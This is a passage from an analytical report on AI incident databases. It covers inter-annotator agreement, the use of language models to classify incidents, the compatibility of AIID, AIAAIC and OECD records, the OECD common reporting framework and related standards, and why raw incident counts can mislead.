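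Before that discussion, the reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act, which ranges from minimal to unacceptable. The severity kappa is based on 100 ratings, one for each of ten types of harm in each of ten incidents. Most incidents cause only a few types of harm, so many of these ratings were probably "negligible", which could partly explain the low kappa, as with Ana and Ben. The EU AI Act kappa is based on only ten ratings, so one different rating could change it a lot.

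The team then compared eight language models with the consensus labels, using the reviewers' agreement with each other as the human baseline.

| Taxonomy | Ratings | Models compared with the human baseline |
|---|---:|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several reached it; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 were furthest above it |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Substantially worse; four of the eight scored below zero |
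| Cause | 30 | All were comfortably above it |
| Risk domain | 10 | Most were close to it; Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it |
| Risk subdomain | 10 | Those below it fell short by about one incident |

To improve the results for the EU AI Act, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their ratings, especially ratings that disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

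The team concluded that the accuracy of language models is comparable to the human baseline. For severity, however, that baseline is low, and a model can apparently beat it even if it often changes its own answers. Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that beat it most clearly, but it was also the least consistent of the eight. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Haiku's average consistency across the five taxonomies was 69 percent, compared with 94 percent for Opus 4.6.

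The comparison also favours the models, because the baseline measures how well two individual reviewers agreed, while the models were scored against the consensus. Suppose each reviewer answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, their mistakes are independent, and discussion always leads them to the right answer. They will both be right on 64 percent of the questions and both wrong on 4 percent, so they will agree on 68 percent. A model that is right 70 percent of the time would beat this baseline despite being less accurate than either reviewer. Comparing the model with each reviewer's original answers would be fairer.

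The improvement on the EU AI Act is even weaker evidence, because the team wrote and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, and some may have fixed mistakes peculiar to those incidents. Trying several versions also makes a high score by luck more likely. If six sets of instructions would each get 60 percent of incidents right in the long run, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would get eight or more out of ten right is about two in three. The real chance would be lower because all the versions were tested on the same incidents, but a good score for the best of six is still partly luck.

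De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, had a similar problem with a larger sample. They asked GPT-5 whether each of 100 AIID incidents had happened at work. Its kappa against the researchers' consensus was 0.66. They then revised the prompt to exclude the main sources of error, and kappa rose to 0.85 on the same 100 incidents. They applied the revised prompt to all 1,256 incidents they had collected. They could have revised the prompt on half of the 100 incidents and tested it on the other half.

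The MIT team plans a larger validation study and a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for checking later versions. The team already states on the MIT AI Incident Tracker website that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article on this is listed as "forthcoming". For now, the published evidence for the labels on 1,600 incidents consists of the ten-incident pilot and some spot-checks. Mylius reported in 2025 that these checks suggested about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. The pilot also did not cover the three harm categories that the team has added to the original ten. Two of these, psychological and epistemic harm, probably require more judgement than most of the others.

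Small samples can also make agreement look better than it is. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and a second annotator sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on every one, for a kappa of 1.00. Two people who usually agree 90 percent of the time would still have about a 12 percent chance of agreeing on all 20. The paper discloses that the second annotator had written a work it cites.

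### Which judgements divide people most

Agreement between classifiers varies greatly with the question they are asked. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of incidents involving children, measured how well two coders agreed on 150 incidents before discussing them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports how well people agreed on whether incidents matched a precise description, such as injury or property damage involving a self-driving car. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged harms that AI applications might cause, with three rating each harm.

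| Question | Study | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the incident happen at work? | De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Kappa 0.79 |
| What type of harm did the child suffer? | *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Alpha 0.73 |
| Does it match the description of harm from chatbots? | *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* | Average kappa 0.68 |
| What failed? | *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Alpha 0.67 |
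| Should an unconfirmed harm be flagged as a plausible worst case? | *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Kappa 0.58 |
| Does it match the description of harm from self-driving cars? | *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* | Average kappa 0.56 |
| What is the EU AI Act risk level? | MIT AI Incident Tracker | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| How severe was the harm? | MIT AI Incident Tracker | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
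| Is this possible harm severe? | *Farsight* | Average weighted kappa 0.09 |

Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement. The usual convention is to draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80 and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. None of the scores in the table reaches 0.80, though the convention applies only to alpha. The scores also aren't strictly comparable, because they use different measures and each depends on how common the possible answers were.

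Raters agreed least about severity in both studies that measured it. *Farsight*'s raters agreed with each other even less than MIT's reviewers did, perhaps because MIT's reviewers had written criteria for each severity level, while *Farsight*'s raters only said how strongly they agreed that "this harm is severe".

The score for self-driving cars is surprisingly low for an observable harm. The raters agreed well on whether a qualifying injury or damage had occurred (0.80), but less well on whether the vehicle qualified (0.67). The description covered only cars above a certain level of automation, which news reports may not include. If that is why the raters disagreed, they were mainly unsure about the technology rather than the harm.

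### Why people disagree

Some disagreements are about values. In Hoffmann and Frase's example of the football camera that followed a referee's bald head, annotators could know every fact and still disagree about whether anyone was harmed. According to Paeth and colleagues, this is partly why repeated revisions of CSET's definitions could not remove all the variation between its annotators.

Other disagreements arise because more than one category fits. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, agreement was lowest where coders had to distinguish improper use from malicious use, or a breach of the norms of a setting from a breach of governance rules. The study describes a 2025 case in which an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The study classified the harm to the student as a loss of rights and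 freedoms rather than physical harm, because he had no bodily injury. Another coder could reasonably have chosen psychological harm. Each incident could have only one label for harm to the individual, so coders who agreed on what happened to him could still choose different labels.

Annotators also disagree when facts are missing, because they fill the gaps differently. The coders in the study of children could not assign any type of individual harm to 112 of the 1,331 incidents because the reports contained too little information.

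Annotators may also disagree about what the incident is. Paeth and colleagues ask whether the Dutch benefits scandal is one event or a separate incident for each family. Disinformation campaigns are similar, because journalists often describe many separate acts as one continuing operation. The AIID has a single record for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. An annotator who thinks this record covers all the crashes will enter a different date and number of deaths from one who thinks it covers the investigation.

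Finally, annotators differ in expertise and care. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three of the authors labelled five incidents. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. In *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025), expert reviewers criticised human classifications for typing errors, wrong locations and a lack of consensus about types of harm.

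CSET's data could help show which of these causes matters most. The AI Incident Database has separate records for individual annotators but doesn't report how often they agreed. A researcher could use these records to calculate agreement separately on the harm, the AI system and the link between them, but would first need to check whether the records contain the annotators' original answers. If annotators changed their answers during peer review, they would appear to have agreed more often than they originally did.

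### Better definitions and consensus

Tighter definitions help most when the problem is an unclear boundary. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers classified 156 failures of services that run AI models for users. Two raters tested draft rules on about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and refined the rules. In a later check of 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89 for four root causes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00. That is very good agreement, but four technical causes are easier to tell apart than dozens of social harms, and the engineers probably knew more about each failure than a journalist could report.

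A rule can also produce consistent labels that leave out something important, so high agreement shows only that coders followed the rule. If a codebook says that being handcuffed without injury is a loss of liberty, every coder will label the Baltimore case the same way, and none will record that the student was frightened.

When people disagree about values, a project can specify whose values annotators should apply. In *Harm is not Universal*, annotators judged images against guidelines that particular communities had defined, and their agreement was high. Annotators can apply a community's rules without sharing its view of harm. But counts of images judged harmful under different communities' guidelines would still measure different things.

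Consensus review, in which annotators discuss their differences and settle on one answer, catches typing errors and overlooked facts. It is less useful for close calls, because another pair of reviewers might have settled on a different answer, yet the final label looks as certain as one everybody agreed on from the start. Projects that use consensus labels should therefore publish how much the annotators agreed before discussion, as the MIT team and the study of children did.

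Even those figures probably overstate how well shared categories would work across organisations. Most of them come from colleagues who worked on the same project with the same instructions and may have picked up the same unwritten habits. A better test would have two organisations classify the same 100 incidents using only the published guide.

### Recording doubt and using several labels

When facts are missing, annotators can record their doubts instead of guessing, using labels such as CSET's "maybe" or GMF's "known" and "potential". Paeth and colleagues note that editors can upgrade or downgrade GMF's labels during review. But annotators may disagree about how much doubt justifies a "maybe".

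Disagreement between classifiers can be used to measure doubt about an incident's category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models independently assign 6,639 incidents to 20 security categories or mark them as out of scope, and treated incidents on which the models could not agree as ambiguous. An analyst can then check whether a trend remains after removing the ambiguous cases. A project with human annotators could allow the same check by keeping each annotator's answer alongside the consensus.

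Allowing several labels per incident helps when more than one category fits. A coder could label the Baltimore case as both a loss of liberty and psychological harm, and the Dutch scandal as both discrimination and financial loss. But coders can then disagree about how many labels to use. Researchers often measure agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder enters "discrimination" and "financial loss" and the other enters only "discrimination", the index is one half, even though neither has made an obvious mistake.

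Scores on this measure can be low. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) compared a language model's labels with human labels for 474 passages about AI from company reports. The average index was 0.73 for broad types of mention, such as whether a passage was about risk, but only 0.33 for ten specific categories of risk. The MIT team suggests having a model score how relevant every category is to an incident. This would show, for example, that an incident was only slightly more about discrimination than about privacy.

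### Language models as classifiers

Language models can classify far more incidents than people have time to read, but early results were mixed. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* found that ChatGPT's agreement with human coders was only about 0.55, and it recommended using language models only to support human annotators.

Chen and colleagues reported a better result for GPT-4. Two experts scored classifications out of ten without knowing whether a person or the model had made them, and the model averaged 7.73 while people averaged 7.17. The experts scored the model on 11 incidents and people on nine, so the difference could reflect which incidents were harder. The human answers may also not have been a good standard. Chen and colleagues marked GPT-4 wrong for locating Stanford University in "Stanford" rather than Palo Alto, but Stanford is the place name in the university's postal address.

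Newer models do much better on some tasks. *Whose Risks Count?* used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify incidents into MIT's 24 risk subdomains and to record who suffered the harm, where it arose and which organisations were responsible. On 100 incidents, the model's kappa against a human coder was 0.92 across all the labels. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also classified a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but 0.66 to 0.84 for the system's deployer.

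These are some of the highest scores for a detailed classification of AI incidents. The detailed codebook and the requirement to support every label with a quotation probably helped. However, the human comparison used only one coder, so it doesn't measure how well two people would have agreed on the same task. The two models come from the same company and may make some of the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would overstate their accuracy.

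A good overall score can also hide a weakness in one part of the task. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* avoids the bias in MIT's comparison by treating an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a rater alongside several people. For incidents with self-driving cars, the model's overall average kappa with the human raters was 0.69, higher than the 0.56 among the people. But on whether a qualifying injury or damage had occurred, the model scored only 0.51, against 0.80 among people. The study used three or four human raters per topic and a single run of the model, so its authors treat it as a basic check.

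Models can also repeat the same mistake. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, the model labelled 40 of the 474 passages as describing actual harm, and all 40 labels were wrong. The researchers therefore manually reviewed every passage in the full collection that the model had labelled as harm. This makes sense when a category is rare, because there are few records to check and a handful of false ones can distort the total. It doesn't find harms that the model missed, so reviewers would also need to check a sample of the records without the label.

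Changing the model can create a false trend, just as hiring a new annotator can. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 were the strongest candidates to replace Sonnet 4, the tracker's current model. The team plans to reclassify the entire AIID with the new model and instructions, because if it used the new model only for new incidents, an apparent rise in severe harm might come from the switch. Few human teams could reread every report each time they improved a definition.

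## Whether records from different databases can be combined

Even if every annotator applied a taxonomy perfectly, a researcher could combine two databases only where both had recorded the same facts. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) submitted an incident to both the AIID and AIAAIC, downloaded their public data and compared the fields. In May 2024 AIAAIC held 905 incidents and the AIID held 657, but only six fields were compatible: the incident's ID, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer.

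AIAAIC had fields for country, sector and harm, and for the system's name, technology, purpose and transparency. The AIID had none of these, so Agarwal and Nene could calculate that 46.9 percent of AIAAIC's incidents had the country label "USA" but could not calculate a matching figure for the AIID. Only the AIID recorded who was harmed, such as patients or Facebook users. Agarwal and Nene also found that only AIAAIC's premium members could see its harm data.

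Of the six shared fields, only the date, developer and deployer can be used for statistics, and company names must first be spelled consistently. Each database numbers its own incidents, so an AIAAIC ID doesn't help anyone find the same event in the AIID. Titles and descriptions are free text, which can't be counted. The description may not be a shared field at all. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, a second paper by Agarwal and Nene (2025), lists an incident summary among the things AIAAIC lacks.

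However, the comparison covers only the databases' basic fields. CSET's taxonomy adds a sector and location to the AIID incidents that CSET annotated, and the AIID now has a field for the systems involved. A new comparison would probably find more overlap, at least for part of the AIID.

Duplicates are another obstacle. The AIID credited AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 incidents, which presumably appear in both databases. Adding the two totals would count these incidents twice. Without a shared ID, the only way to find duplicates is to compare titles, dates and companies.

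### A proposed standard schema

Agarwal and Nene propose a standard schema of 30 fields for all incident databases. Four of the fields hold private details about the submitter and their sources. According to their comparison, five of the other 26 were already in both the AIID and AIAAIC, 13 were only in AIAAIC, two were only in the AIID, and six were in neither: the application's version, the severity and cause of the incident, and harm to property, mental health and human rights.

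Marking each field only "yes" or "no" makes converting records look easier than it is. Agarwal and Nene mark AIAAIC as having a field for physical harm, but the AIAAIC fields they list are for "individual", "societal" and "environmental" harm, plus several kinds of harm to the organisation involved. Individual harm includes both a broken leg and a panic attack, so somebody would have to reread each case to fill in the new schema's separate fields for physical and psychological harm.

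### How to map one field onto another

A mapping is a set of rules for converting one database's values into another's. Country is a good test because AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, AIM, both record it. A researcher who wants to add AIAAIC's incidents to AIM's has to pair the two fields, choose an equivalent for each value, and decide what to do when there isn't one. The table applies these steps to three of the most common country values that Agarwal and Nene found in AIAAIC.

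| AIAAIC value | Incidents | Converted value | Information lost |
|---|---:|---|---|
| USA | 424 | United States | None, if both fields mean the same thing |
| USA; Global | 26 | United States | The incident also affected other countries |
| Global | 21 | Blank | The incident was worldwide, not of unknown location |

The US share of AIAAIC's incidents depends on the counting rule. It is 46.9 percent if only "USA" counts as American, 49.7 percent if "USA; Global" also counts, and 52 percent if every global incident counts as partly American. These differences are small for the US, but adding 21 global incidents to a country with only ten of its own would triple its total.

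More seriously, the two fields may not mean the same thing. AIM records where an event occurred. Agarwal and Nene describe AIAAIC's field as covering an incident's geographic origin "and/or primary extent". If someone in one country defrauds a victim in another, an AIAAIC editor could enter either country, and no conversion rule can determine which meaning the editor used.

It is also easier to convert detailed records to simpler ones than the reverse. An analyst can change "USA; Global" to "United States", but restoring the lost detail requires going back to the sources. Combined data therefore tends to have only as much detail as the less detailed database.

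Mylius suggests using language models to reclassify old records under a single taxonomy, which would give previously incompatible datasets a consistent structure. Because the model works from the original reports, it can recover details that a mapping between taxonomies would lose. But it can't recover facts missing from the reports, such as the software version, or add events missing from the databases.

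Reclassification also doesn't settle which events belong in the combined data. AIAAIC has a record about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Agarwal and Nene consider the label "AI incident" inaccurate here because no AI application produced the smog. But the OECD's definition includes environmental harm that results indirectly from developing AI, so the smog could arguably qualify. Anyone merging the databases has to decide such cases before the totals are meaningful.

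### The OECD's common reporting framework

In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework meant to give countries the same information about AI incidents while leaving them free to respond under their own laws. Perset and colleagues began with 88 candidate criteria, each a piece of information that a report could contain. They took these from an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, the AIID, the OECD's portal on product recalls, and AIM.

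The framework includes all ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources, such as the country, the sector and the affected stakeholders. Its developers added 19 more that they considered essential, such as the amount of harm and details about the person submitting the report. About two-thirds of the 29 criteria therefore reflect expert judgement rather than overlap between existing systems.

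Perset and colleagues sorted the criteria into eight groups, which they call dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Incident metadata | Title, date, country | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | Type, severity | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | Affected stakeholders, human rights | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | Industry, breadth of deployment | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | Role of the training data | 10 | 1 |
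| AI model | Role of the model, usage rights | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | The system's task and autonomy | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident | 6 | 3 |

Technical details were cut the most, with only four of 25 candidates about data and models kept. This makes the form practical for the public, who rarely know how a company trained its system, but less useful to engineers. A separate CSET proposal for mandatory reporting would require much more, including technical documentation of the model and its data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* attributes such differences to a lack of agreement about what reports are for. A report meant to explain a failure needs more technical detail than one meant only to identify a case worth investigating.

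Four of the criteria have lists of values that are especially important for comparison. Each list also includes "other".

| Criterion | Values |
|---|---|
| Harm type | Physical; psychological; reputational; economic or property; environmental; public interest or critical infrastructure; human or fundamental rights |
| Severity | Hazard; serious hazard; incident; serious incident; disaster |
| Affected stakeholders | Consumers; children; workers; trade unions; business; government; civil society; general public |
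| Link to the AI system | Direct links: direct cause, contributing factor or failure to act. Indirect links: overreliance and intentional misuse, human error or a breach of legal requirements |

The list of links fills a gap in CSET's framework, which has no stated rule for omissions. Perset and colleagues define "failure to act" as a system's failure to detect or respond to something it was expected to handle, such as when fraud detection software misses suspicious transactions. By this definition, Uber's software failed to act when it didn't brake for Elaine Herzberg, if people expected it to brake in emergencies. Annotators could still disagree about that, since Uber had deliberately left emergency braking to the operator.

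Another value on the list, "overreliance and intentional misuse," covers both a doctor who accepts an AI tool's wrong recommendation and someone who uses face recognition to spy on people. These cases call for different responses, since the doctor needs better training or a better tool and the spy needs to be stopped. Reporters can explain in a text box which one they mean, but a count of the labels would mix the two.

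Unlike CSET's 2021 scale, the OECD's severity scale separates hazards from actual harm. But the form lets a reporter choose more than one severity level for the same event, so a database would need a rule for reports marked both "incident" and "disaster".

### Reporting the Brad Pitt scam

The OECD's article *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the framework with the story of a woman who believed she was in contact with the actor Brad Pitt. The scammers convinced her with deepfake videos and AI-generated images, then asked for money, at first in small amounts. She eventually handed over €830,000. A report on this case has to meet only seven of the 29 criteria:

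| Mandatory criterion | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Scammers use deepfakes of Brad Pitt to defraud a woman |
| Description | Scammers posed as the actor online, sent the victim AI-generated videos and images, and persuaded her to pay them €830,000 |
| Link to the AI system | Overreliance and intentional misuse (malicious use) |
| Submitter | Name of the organisation, contact details and connection to the case, such as a researcher who has studied it |
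| Supporting material | News reports; the OECD's article |
| Severity | Incident or serious incident |
| Harm type | Economic or property; psychological |

Two people who agreed on every fact could fill in the last two rows differently. One might count the loss of €830,000 as a "serious incident", while the other might reserve that label for deaths and injuries. One might add "reputational" harm because the scammers used Pitt's name and face. They could also disagree about the link, and one might reasonably add "contributing factor", because the deception depended on long conversations as well as the deepfakes.

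The completed form would let a regulator find the case in a search for malicious use that caused financial loss. But the form doesn't require the date or location of the scam, the kind of person it affected or the software the scammers used. A careful reporter might put some of this in the description, where a person or a language model could find it later, but a search of the structured fields would miss it.

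### Optional fields

The framework does not require a report to include the affected stakeholders, date, country, industry, system name and version, or the organisations that developed or deployed the system. Stakeholders and country are among the ten criteria that most of the OECD's sources already shared. A complete report can therefore lack some of the information that existing databases are most likely to have.

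Blank fields can make a comparison almost worthless. Suppose a country receives 1,000 incident reports. Only 400 name the AI system, and 100 of those name the same chatbot. The chatbot was involved in at least 10 percent of the incidents. If all 600 blank reports also concerned it, its share would be 70 percent. The true figure is probably in between, but the data can't narrow the range unless the blanks are random. Usually they aren't, because people recognise a popular product's name more easily than the name of a program running inside a welfare office.

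Making every field mandatory is a problem when reporters may not know the answers. The woman in the Pitt case could not have known which image generator the scammers used. If the form had required a name, she might have guessed or given up. Perset and colleagues also let national authorities make more fields mandatory on their own forms. This helps an authority that needs complete data for one country, but it can create differences between countries' data. If Germany required the system's name and France didn't, a product could appear to cause more incidents in Germany only because reporters there had to identify it.

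A better compromise would be to require an answer but accept "unknown". Otherwise, a blank could mean either that nobody knew the answer or that somebody skipped the question. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends that reporters mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown. It also recommends linking an initial report to later ones through a shared ID, so that investigators can add details as they discover them. If other databases kept that ID, it would also help identify duplicates.

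### Who has adopted it

The OECD planned to test the framework by letting outsiders submit incidents to AIM. In September 2025, AIM's methodology page, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, still described this process as under development, and the OECD does not appear to have announced a launch since. AIM uses some of the framework's criteria, such as industry and affected stakeholders, but a language model fills them in from up to three news articles per event. This tests the categories but not whether victims, companies or officials can complete the form.

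No national authority appears to have adopted the OECD's form unchanged. In its draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission says it intends to align with AIM and the common framework, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. But the Commission has its own reporting template, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds narrower than the OECD's on who was affected and more detailed on the product's identity and the incident's dates.

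The framework has had more influence on technical standards. In spring 2025, the OECD asked the standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn it into a standard, and they agreed. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, which project editor Garris presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, reports that the working draft has 36 data elements and aims to remain compatible with the OECD's 29. The target date for publication is October 2027. The standard will not determine who must report which incidents, or to whom.

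Databases with compatible fields can still produce totals that aren't comparable, because they may define an incident differently. The ISO/IEC draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", which includes near misses. The OECD would class many of those near misses as hazards. A country that counted every report under the ISO/IEC definition would therefore have more incidents than one that used the OECD's, even if the same events had occurred in both. An analyst could correct for this if both countries recorded whether harm occurred, but not from the totals alone.

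The European standards body ETSI also published two technical specifications in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets out a "global framework" for describing incidents, and *Part 2* (2026) covers a common container for the reports. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, AIID founder McGregor (2026) credits the OECD framework with starting both the ETSI and ISO processes. He also warns that security specialists and product safety specialists need different things from incident reports, and that imposing either group's norms on the other slows adoption.

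In April 2026 the Government of India (2026) officially issued its own standard schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in telecommunications and critical digital infrastructure. The standard's title closely resembles that of Agarwal and Nene's second paper, and Agarwal works at the government engineering centre behind the standard. The centre plans to extend the standard to other sectors and promote it through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. A document listed by the ITU (2026) shows that by June 2026 India was proposing changes to a draft ITU recommendation on incident databases for cable networks.

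If the Indian standard keeps the paper's categories, converting its records to the OECD's format will lose information. Agarwal and Nene separate economic harm from property harm, which the OECD combines. Their category for legal and regulatory harm, such as a fine, has no exact OECD equivalent. Their severity scale for infrastructure runs from "low", for brief slowdowns, to "critical", for nationwide outages, while the OECD's scale starts with hazards that have harmed nobody. One official might convert a nationwide outage to "serious incident" and another to "disaster".

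### One taxonomy or several?

A single taxonomy would make it easier to detect problems across borders. Suppose 20 countries each receive three reports of the same fault in a medical AI system. Three reports might not attract attention in any one country, but 60 would if the countries classified them the same way and someone combined them. Agarwal and Nene also argue that standard categories for harm, severity and cause would let people follow trends and compare sectors.

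Perset and colleagues add that countries should agree now because aligning established systems later would be expensive. They don't estimate the cost, and language models have probably reduced part of it. The OECD is using them to re-annotate AIM entries from before November 2024, when it changed its method. But a model can't rewrite laws, retrain officials or recover facts that nobody collected. Countries therefore have much more reason to agree early on which facts to collect than on how to label them.

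By contrast, McGregor (2021) says in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the AIID offers no "canonical source of truth" because reasonable people can have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. The AIID therefore attaches multiple reports to an incident and accepts taxonomies from different organisations. If it had made CSET's categories official, its records would have no standard place for psychological harm.

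*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* defends the use of multiple taxonomies because some classify why an incident happened and others what harm it caused, so a database can use both. An engineer investigating Arkansas's home care algorithm needs to know what was wrong with the software, while a lawyer for the people who lost care needs to know how it affected them. According to the paper, conflicting definitions of an incident do cause friction, because a definition can determine who has a legal duty to report.

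This is a good argument for having one taxonomy of causes and another of harms, but a weaker one for having two taxonomies of harm that use "privacy" for different sets of events. McGregor's argument from reasonable disagreement can justify two such taxonomies, but the disagreement is informative only if people apply both to the same incidents. Otherwise a researcher can't tell whether two results differ because of the categories or the incidents.

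In 2021, McGregor announced that CSET had classified every incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The database then grew faster than annotators could classify new incidents, so although some incidents have now been classified from more than one perspective, others have not been classified.

The two sides are closer in practice than in their slogans. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) says that a new taxonomy should not substantially duplicate an existing one, should have unique identifiers for its categories, and should ideally be mappable to other major taxonomies. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) calls for many databases with different purposes that all share their data, and lists common data fields among the possible next steps for NIST. The OECD lets countries add to its form.

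It makes sense for databases to standardise facts but allow several interpretations. The date and place of an incident and the product involved don't depend on anyone's theory of harm, so databases can record them in the same way. People can reasonably disagree, however, about whether an incident was discrimination. If each database keeps its sources and labels each interpretation with the taxonomy it came from, researchers can reclassify the cases.

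However, some fields fall between fact and interpretation. For example, a "nudify" app and the image model inside it can have different developers, so a standard would need a rule for which developer to record.

Common fields also won't help if organisations don't share their records. McGregor had hoped for a network of databases run by companies, governments and nonprofits, but in June 2026 he wrote that it had not developed as planned. Companies fear that a written account of harm could be used against them in court, and governments face political resistance to collecting information that could increase powerful companies' liability.

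### When the categories change

Even records within a single database can become incompatible when its categories change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* asks how categories can keep up with technology without constant revisions that break comparisons over time. If a database adds a category for psychological harm in 2026, a chart of its records may make such harm seem to begin that year, but without the category the chart would keep omitting it.

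Changes to definitions can also distort comparisons. Agarwal and Nene doubted that a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft was an AI incident, citing a 2023 OECD paper whose definition didn't mention intellectual property. The OECD's 2024 definition includes breaches of laws that protect intellectual property. A researcher who applied each year's definition to that year's events could find a sudden rise in incidents that came only from the new wording.

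Reclassifying every old record makes old and new records comparable if the sources still exist and contain the necessary facts. When that is too expensive, the database's maintainers can classify a random sample under both versions of the taxonomy. Suppose a new version splits "financial loss" into fraud and other losses, and annotators find that 70 of 100 sampled records involve fraud. If the database has 1,000 such records, probably about 600 to 800 of them involve fraud. This estimate is enough to extend a trend to earlier years, but an investigator looking for earlier frauds would still have to search the 900 records that were not sampled.

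## Why incident counts can mislead even when categories match

Suppose every annotator agreed and every database used the same fields. A chart with twice as many chatbot incidents this year as last still wouldn't prove that chatbots had become more dangerous. People may have used them more, or journalists may have written about them more. A count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

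Exposure is the amount of AI use that gives a harm the opportunity to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. In this invented example, use of a chatbot triples and the share of harms recorded doubles:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 1 million | 3 million |
| Harms per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Harms | 100 | 300 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 60 |

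The count rises sixfold, although each conversation is as risky as before. Part of that rise is real, because 200 more people were harmed. If the developer had halved the risk in year 2, there would have been 150 harms and 30 records, so the count would have tripled even though the product had become safer. A crisis line needs the total number of harms to plan its staffing, while a regulator needs the rate of harm per conversation to judge the product.

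The same problem affects comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample of US-registered firms except Alphabet. But more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

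### How harms reach a database

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-step funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and get that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope.

Losses multiply across the six steps between a harm and its entry in the database. If 90 percent of one type of harm passes each step, about 53 percent is recorded, but if only half passes each step, less than 2 percent is. A US chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral is likely to be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be, because no victim can afford to sue and no journalist notices the pattern.

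The language of the sources can bias incident counts. The OECD's monitor depends on a news service that processes over 150,000 English articles a day, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* also uses mostly English sources, and it warns against treating its figures on harm to children as global. News coverage is also more likely to include dramatic events than harms that build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot.

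Rates are also hard to calculate from news-based records because they lack technical detail, and an analyst needs to know which product was involved to find out how many people used it. More than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Even a known product can change substantially while keeping its name.

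These biases would distort trends less if they were constant, but they change over time. AIID incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton told Booth that more media scrutiny was part of the reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes an opposing effect, in which each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests, without measuring it, that this growing underreporting outweighs the extra attention.

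Searches for older cases, like those behind the AIID's Kosovo cluster, also change past totals. Atherton reports that some of the 109 incidents the AIID added between February and April 2026 concern scams from 2023 and 2024. The totals for those years were therefore still rising in 2026. Recent periods have had less time to accumulate records. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AIID.

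One possible correction is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of news about AI. The OECD reports on its monitor's home page that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This method partly adjusts for media interest, but not for how much AI is used. More articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the share, even if just as many harms occurred.

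### What one entry counts

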